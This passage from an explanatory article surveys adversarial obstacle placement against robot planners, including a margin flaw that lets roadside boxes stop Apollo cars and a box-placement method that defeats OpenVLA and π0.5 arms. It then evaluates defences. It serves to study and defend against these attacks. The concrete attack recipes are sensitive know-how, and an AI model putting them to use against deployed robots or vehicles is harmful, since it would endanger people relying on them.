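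One flaw in Apollo shows how this can happen. The software kept a margin of 0.4 metres from objects on each side of the lane and assumed that the car was 2.11 metres wide. Suppose a lane is 2.9 metres wide and there is a box just outside each edge. The software subtracts 0.8 metres for the margins, which leaves 2.1 metres. That is one centimetre less than the assumed width of the car, so the software treats the lane as blocked, even though the car would fit between the boxes.

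In simulations, cardboard boxes or parked bikes completely off the road could stop the car permanently on an empty road or in front of an empty intersection. An attacker only has to place the objects, but PlanFuzz needs access to the software's code to find the flaws, so its main use is to help developers find them before an attacker does.

### Boxes around a robot arm

Learned planners for robot arms also have trouble with new objects. In *Neural MP* (2024), the planner succeeded 63.33% of the time when researchers put a drawer, a monitor or a pot in the way while the arm was moving. They did not choose the positions to mislead the planner.

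Tang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Occluding the Solution Space*, did choose where to put obstacles, but without consulting the planner under attack. Their method uses only the arm's geometry, the scene and the task:

1. Generate 15,000 arm positions that don't collide with anything.
2. Record how often the arm occupies each small region of space. Positions that leave the arm more room and freedom to move count for more.
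3. Place a 5-centimetre box where it covers the most heavily used space between the start and the goal.
4. Repeat for each further box, counting only space that the earlier boxes don't cover.

The boxes had to stay at least 10 centimetres from the starting position and the goal, so the attacker could not cover the goal. Steps 1 and 2 took about 21 minutes, after which the method needed just over a second for each new task.

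The researchers first attacked three conventional planners in three simulated scenes. None of the planners found a motion within five seconds with five adversarially chosen boxes, but they succeeded in 73% to 99% of runs with five randomly placed ones. On a real arm, the planner could still succeed with one adversarially chosen box but consistently failed with three or five.

Tang and colleagues then used the method against OpenVLA and π0.5, two vision-language-action models. These are neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The table shows the models' success rates.

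| Model | Boxes | Random positions | Chosen positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1 | 45.6% | 34.0% |
| OpenVLA | 3 | 43.6% | 0% |
| OpenVLA | 5 | 43.2% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 1 | 58.6% | 47.4% |
| π0.5 | 3 | 58.4% | 14.2% |
| π0.5 | 5 | 52.2% | 0% |

A single chosen box did only modestly more harm than a random one, but three chosen boxes did far more. The comparison with random boxes matters because both models already failed about half the time with them. Tang and colleagues did not report the models' success rates without added boxes, so how much harm the random boxes did is unknown.

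### Blocking every motion or exploiting an error?

The attack on robot arms aims to leave no possible motion, whereas an attack on a learned error needs at least one good motion to remain. If $F(B)$ is the set of motions that can still complete the task after the attacker adds boxes $B$, the two aims are

$$\text{blocking: } F(B) = \varnothing \qquad\qquad \text{exploiting an error: } F(B) \neq \varnothing, \text{ but the planner still fails}$$

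On the two-gap map, blocking both gaps leaves no path, while blocking (5,3) can only expose an error.

This difference explains how Tang and colleagues could attack a model without knowing anything about it. All planners for the same arm must move it through the same space, so filling that space hinders them all. Obstacles chosen by another method to defeat a conventional planner also reduced OpenVLA's success to 18.8% with three boxes and to zero with five. Shared geometry explains this more naturally than a shared learned error does.

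But the results don't prove that every motion was blocked. The conventional planners sample possible motions and had only five seconds, so they could have missed one that was hard to find. With three chosen boxes, they succeeded in 22% to 65% of runs, depending on the scene and the planner. OpenVLA never succeeded with three boxes. If it faced the same scenes, at least some of its failures were avoidable.

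Some of these failures may have happened because OpenVLA copes poorly with any added object, rather than because the chosen boxes exploited a specific weakness. To find out, researchers could give a conventional planner much more time on each altered scene and keep only the scenes where it finds a motion. They could then compare chosen and random boxes in scenes where the remaining motions are equally difficult. If the model still failed more often with the chosen boxes, that would be much better evidence of the weakness that adversarial maps are meant to expose.

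## What protects a planner against added obstacles?

The owner of a robot can train its planner to cope with added obstacles, or leave the planner alone and check its maps and paths. Training helps with the kinds of change the planner was trained on. The checks take little computation, but each catches only some kinds of harm. For example, checking against an exact planner reveals a learned planner's errors, but the exact planner still plans around a false obstacle on the map as if it were real.

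### Retraining on one barrier

Chen and colleagues published a defence together with their 2018 attack on A3C. For each map, they randomly picked one of the barriers that had defeated the trained robot, retrained the robot with that barrier in place, and tested it on the others. The defence worked against a barrier if the robot now arrived in time.

They compared this with ordinary adversarial training, which uses many altered maps, and with gradient regularisation, which trains a network so that small changes to its input have little effect on its output.

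| Defence | Barriers that no longer worked | Training time, 10 by 10 | Training time, 100 by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on one barrier | 95.50% | 256 s | 1,456 s |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 96.54% | 984 s | 32,259 s |
| Gradient regularisation | 83.67% | not reported | not reported |

Training with a single barrier protected the planner almost as well as training with many, and on the largest maps it cut training time from about nine hours to 24 minutes. Gradient regularisation did worst, probably because a barrier turns an open direction into a closed one, which is a large change to what the robot senses.

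Protection fell from 98.64% on 10 by 10 maps to 93.89% on 100 by 100 maps. The paper's text gives 93.89% as the lowest result, but its table shows 93.02% for 70 by 70 maps. Most barriers that still worked were in parts of the band where the original map already had many obstacles.

These averages can make the robot look safer than it is, because an attacker needs only one barrier that works. On a typical 100 by 100 map, about 182 of the 198 barriers worked before retraining and about 11 still worked afterwards. An attacker with a copy of the retrained robot could find one of the 11 by trying all 198.

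### Why the other barriers are a weak test

The same method produced the training barrier and all the test barriers, and it placed them across the same band, which it had calculated from the original robot's values. A robot could therefore pass the test by learning a single new route that avoids the band.

Suppose a robot retrains on the two-gap map with (4,4) blocked and learns to go down column 2, along row 7 and up column 6. The method's other two barriers on this map, at (4,3) and (4,5), are no longer in its way, so the defence scores 100%. But an attacker who watches the retrained robot can block (7,4) instead. If the robot has stopped learning, it gets stuck there even though the upper gap is open.

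The retrained robot might also keep using the lower gap on the original map, where it needs 10 moves instead of 4. Chen and colleagues did not report how their retrained robots performed on the original maps. They also didn't recalculate the band from the retrained robot's values and attack again, which would have been a much better test of the defence.

Retraining can even help the attacker, because it takes time, and Chen and colleagues designed their 2021 attack to cause that delay. An owner can avoid this by retraining the robot overnight on barriers the owner chooses, rather than whenever something blocks its way.

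### Training against false observations

In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) studied an attacker who changes what robots observe but leaves the grid's walls and goals in place. Four robots share an 8 by 8 grid, and each sees only the 5 by 5 patch around it. Each robot's network receives its patch as 75 zeros and ones that show obstacles, other robots and a hint about the goal's direction.

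Before every move, the attacker can shift each of these numbers by up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.2, a free cell can look one-fifth blocked. One wrong move can delay the whole team, because a robot that turns the wrong way may block another.

Ahmed's defence has two stages. The first trains the network on altered observations and penalises it if a small change to an observation has a large effect on its choice of move. Ahmed then keeps the version that performs best under attack. The second stage, smoothing, repeatedly adds random noise to an observation and trains the network to pick the same move for a clear majority of the noisy versions.

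The table shows the share of robots that reached their goals in time. The 21 attack settings include calculated changes, random noise and missing inputs.

| Training | No attack | Average of 21 attack settings | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 73.3% | 2.5% |
| Adversarial | 96.7% | 92.4% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 95.0% | 94.8% | 77.5% |

This was a harder test than the one for A3C, because Ahmed calculated new attacks against each defended network. The 2.5% figure is puzzling because Ahmed attributes it to a simple one-step attack with a limit of 0.20, yet 72.5% of the robots still reached their goals under a more thorough search with the same limit. The figure may have come from one of the other settings. Under the thorough search, the full defence raised success from 72.5% to 82.5% at a limit of 0.20, and from 42.5% to 75.8% at 0.30.

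Smoothing also provides a certificate, a proof that small changes cannot alter the chosen move. If the network picks the same move for a share $p$ of the noisy copies, that move is safe from any change of total size up to

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, which Ahmed set to 0.10, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. A share of 98%, for example, gives an $R$ of about 0.21. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts.

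The average $R$ for the full defence was 0.141, which is too small to cover the attacks in the experiment. Shifting all 75 numbers by 0.2 is a change of size $0.2\sqrt{75} \approx 1.7$. Adding a false obstacle by turning a single 0 into a 1 is a change of size 1, which the certificate does not cover either.

The certificate also applies only to a robot that takes a vote over many noisy copies before each move. Voting lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65%, so Ahmed recommends using the network without voting, which gives up the guarantee. A variant that added smoothing only after the other training had a higher average $R$ of 0.207, but 57.5% of its robots reached their goals without an attack.

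On a grid of zeros and ones, a simpler defence would be to round every number before it enters the network, which would undo any shift smaller than 0.5. Neither rounding nor smoothing would detect a complete false obstacle. Training a robot to ignore false obstacles would be dangerous, because the network receives the same input for real ones. Ahmed tested only 8 by 8 grids with four robots, so the results may not apply to a warehouse.

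### Training on maps designed to be hard

A program can also generate difficult maps for a planner to practise on. If the program simply looks for maps on which the planner fails, it will soon produce maps with no route to the goal. Many methods therefore look for high regret, the gap between the best possible result on a map and the planner's own result:

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, m) = U(\pi^*_m, m) - U(\pi, m)$$

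Here $U$ is the reward earned on map $m$, $\pi$ is the planner being trained, and $\pi^*_m$ is the best possible planner for that map. Blocking both gaps on the two-gap map gives no regret, because no planner can reach the goal. Blocking only (4,4) gives no regret if the robot arrives in 10 moves, but high regret if it never arrives. High regret is therefore a sign of a fault in the planner.

In theory, this training could protect against every added obstacle that leaves a way through. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) explains that if neither the map generator nor the planner can improve against the other, the planner must be able to solve every solvable map. Real training isn't guaranteed to reach that point, and regret usually has to be estimated because the best possible result is unknown. PAIRED, an early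 method, uses a second agent's result instead. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that PAIRED helped a game-playing agent in unfamiliar rooms, although the agent had trained only in a much smaller environment.

Mead and colleagues' generator builds a maze while the agent explores it, so it can more easily learn which walls caused trouble. On 13 by 13 mazes, it did about as well as methods that select from random mazes, but training took about four times as long. To avoid rewarding impossible mazes, it gives a score of zero to any maze the agent has never solved. This also discards solvable mazes on which the agent always fails, which are the ones an attacker would look for. On an ordinary grid map, A* could distinguish solvable mazes from impossible ones.

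In *PACE*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) generate random 15 by 15 mazes, make a trial training update on each, and keep the mazes that change the network's weights most, rather than estimating regret. On 12 mazes designed by people, their agents solved 96.4%, compared with 80.8% for the best earlier method they tested. Both figures exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the results. On 51 by 51 mazes, their agents solved only 72.3%, even with no attacker.

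A language model can also design its own practice maps. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), the model reviews its results after each round of training and chooses settings for the next, such as the share of cells that are holes. The map generator uses an exact planner for several robots.

Training on varied maps also helps. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots with laser scanners using four kinds of generated map. A robot trained only on open spaces with scattered obstacles reached the goal on 99.5% of new maps of that kind but on only 3.3% of mazes, mostly because it drove straight into walls. Training on all four kinds raised the average success rate to 91.5%, although the rate on mazes was still only 76.7%.

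Training can also concentrate on the moments when a planner makes a mistake. Andreychuk, Yakovlev and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Learnable Multi-Agent Pathfinding Solvers with Active Fine-Tuning*, improved a network that steers many robots on a shared grid. Their method works as follows:

1. Let the network steer the robots on a random map, and save every 16th position.
2. Use a fast solver to estimate the cost of finishing from each saved position.
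3. Find the largest rise in cost from one saved position to the next, which suggests that the network made bad moves in between.
4. If the rise is large enough, let the solver work for longer on the position just before it, and add the corrected moves to the training data.

The extra training took 77 hours on four powerful graphics processors. The improved network had 2 million parameters and performed about as well as or better than an earlier version with 85 million. In the largest test, 99.9% of just over a million robots reached their goals, but a few got stuck.

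The same method could repair errors that added obstacles expose. After finding a cell that misleads the planner, the owner could use A* to generate the correct moves on the altered map and add them to the training data. The test maps in these studies were random or designed in advance. Nobody searched for an obstacle that would defeat the trained agent, so the results are evidence of better planning on new maps but only indirect evidence of protection against an attacker.

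### Testing every single obstacle

An owner who knows the map can try every single insertion before the robot sets off. For each free cell $b$ other than the start and the goal, the owner blocks $b$, runs both the learned planner and an exact planner, and records the worst ratio of their path lengths:

$$\max_b \frac{L'(b)}{C'(b)}$$

If the goal is reachable but the learned planner doesn't reach it, the ratio counts as infinite. The owner should also record the largest increase in reference cost.

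The two-gap map has 42 cells to test. Blocking (4,3), (4,4) or (4,5) lengthens the reference path from 4 moves to 10, and blocking any of the other 39 leaves it unchanged. A single obstacle can still add six moves to the route of a planner that passes all 42 tests, but no single obstacle can expose a fault in that planner on this trip.

For one trip on a 28 by 28 map, the test takes seconds. Testing every pair of start and goal takes longer, but a VIN can use one set of values for all trips to the same goal. With 625 free cells, it would need about 390,000 sets of values. Computing them at a hundredth of a second each would take a little over an hour, plus the time to trace the paths.

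The result is out of date once a shelf moves. A barrier of several cells could also still make the planner fail. The owner could test short barriers separately, since a 28 by 28 grid has fewer than 1,500 places for a straight three-cell barrier. If any cells prove harmful, the owner can keep them clear, retrain the planner or use A* for the affected trips.

### Running an exact planner alongside

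An exact planner can also check the learned planner on every trip. If the learned planner finds no path, or its path is more than, say, 10% longer than the exact planner's, the robot follows the exact planner's path instead. With (5,3) blocked on the two-gap map, this check would reject a 10-move path through the lower gap because A* finds a 4-move path.

The check takes very little time. In *Maze Runner* (2026), A* found the shortest path on a 333-by-612 grid (more than 200,000 cells) in 6 milliseconds. At that speed, an owner with a complete grid map might reasonably use A* for every trip instead of the learned planner.

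A learned system can still help drive the robot along the route. Jestel and colleagues gave their network the directions of the next few points on an A* path. Average success rose from 90.2% to 98.9%, and success on mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%. On successful trips, the robots took routes 7% to 8% longer than the A* path, compared with 23% to 28% longer without the directions. A simple controller that followed the same kind of path succeeded 96.8% of the time at 1 metre per second but only 24.9% at 2 metres per second, because it could not slow down for tight passages. The network could drive at up to 3 metres per second.

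However, the comparison cannot reveal a false obstacle like the ones Szvoren and colleagues used, because both planners would treat it as real.

The check is also harder to run when no exact planner is available. Mehta and colleagues note that their search needs a map or a simulator to predict the result of each action. For tests of robot arms with added obstacles, *Masked Generative Motion Planning with Geometry-Guided Token Search* (2026) first gives a conventional planner up to 60 seconds to find a motion, so that later failures can be attributed to the learned planner. That wait is reasonable in a laboratory but too long before every movement. Conventional planners for robot arms can also fail, as they did with the boxes that Tang and colleagues added.

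### Catching a robot that repeats itself

A robot can detect a loop by keeping a list of the cells it has visited. If its VIN always makes the same move in a given cell, a single return to a visited cell proves a loop. Bumping into a wall counts as a return, because the robot stays in the same cell. The robot can then run A* to find a path from its current cell. If the map is complete, the owner can trace the VIN's path in software and catch the loop before the robot moves.

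This check needs almost no memory or computing time, but it misses paths that are much too long but never repeat a cell. If a robot explores or remembers where it has been, returning to an earlier cell is weaker evidence of a problem, since backing out of a dead end may be correct.

In a small maze, one of Jestel and colleagues' real robots entered a dead end, came out, drove into the same dead end again and never reached the goal, which is the kind of failure that makes the check useful. A version with memory tried two dead ends once each and then found the way. In simulation, memory raised the success rate on mazes from 70.3% to 81.0%, a much smaller gain than the A* guidance produced.

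### Comparing the map with the building

To catch a false obstacle, the robot has to compare its map with something the attacker has not altered, such as readings from its own sensors. If the map shows a box where a laser scanner detects empty floor, the map is probably wrong. This check requires little extra if the robot already has a scanner, but the scanner has to be in range and have a clear view of the spot. The check also fails if the attacker controls the sensor readings as well as the map.

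A detour can take the robot away from a reported obstacle before it can check whether the obstacle is real. On the two-gap map, the robot can check without making extra moves. Suppose the map shows a new obstacle at (4,4), and the robot can sense only the cells next to it. It can first move to (4,3), which is on one of the shortest detours. If the obstacle is false, the robot goes straight through and arrives in 4 moves. If it is real, the robot turns down and arrives in 10, as it would have by starting the detour at once. A planner that prefers routes past newly reported obstacles could often check them without adding moves.

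Sensors can also detect real obstacles that are missing from the map. *Maze Runner* tested this with a simulated pillar that was not on the planner's map. When the pillar stood in the middle of the path, a safety rule stopped the robot about half a metre away, and the robot stayed there despite having 3.2 metres of free space on one side. When the pillar stood 0.4 metres off the path, the robot drove around it. The safety rule prevented a collision both times, but the robot would probably have had to add the pillar to the map and plan again to get past it when it stood in the middle of the path.

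Comparing the current map with an earlier one is even simpler. On a 28 by 28 grid, it takes 784 comparisons and finds every added cell, including those outside the view of the robot's sensors. But it does not distinguish an attack from an ordinary delivery of pallets, so it would raise many false alarms in a busy warehouse. It also misses any obstacle that was already on the earlier map, and it is useless if the attacker can change both maps.

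A real obstacle passes the sensor check, and an exact planner will correctly go around it. The remaining delay depends on the building's layout, which the owner may be able to change. Opening a third gap at (3,4) on the two-gap map would shorten the detour around (4,4) from 10 moves to 6.
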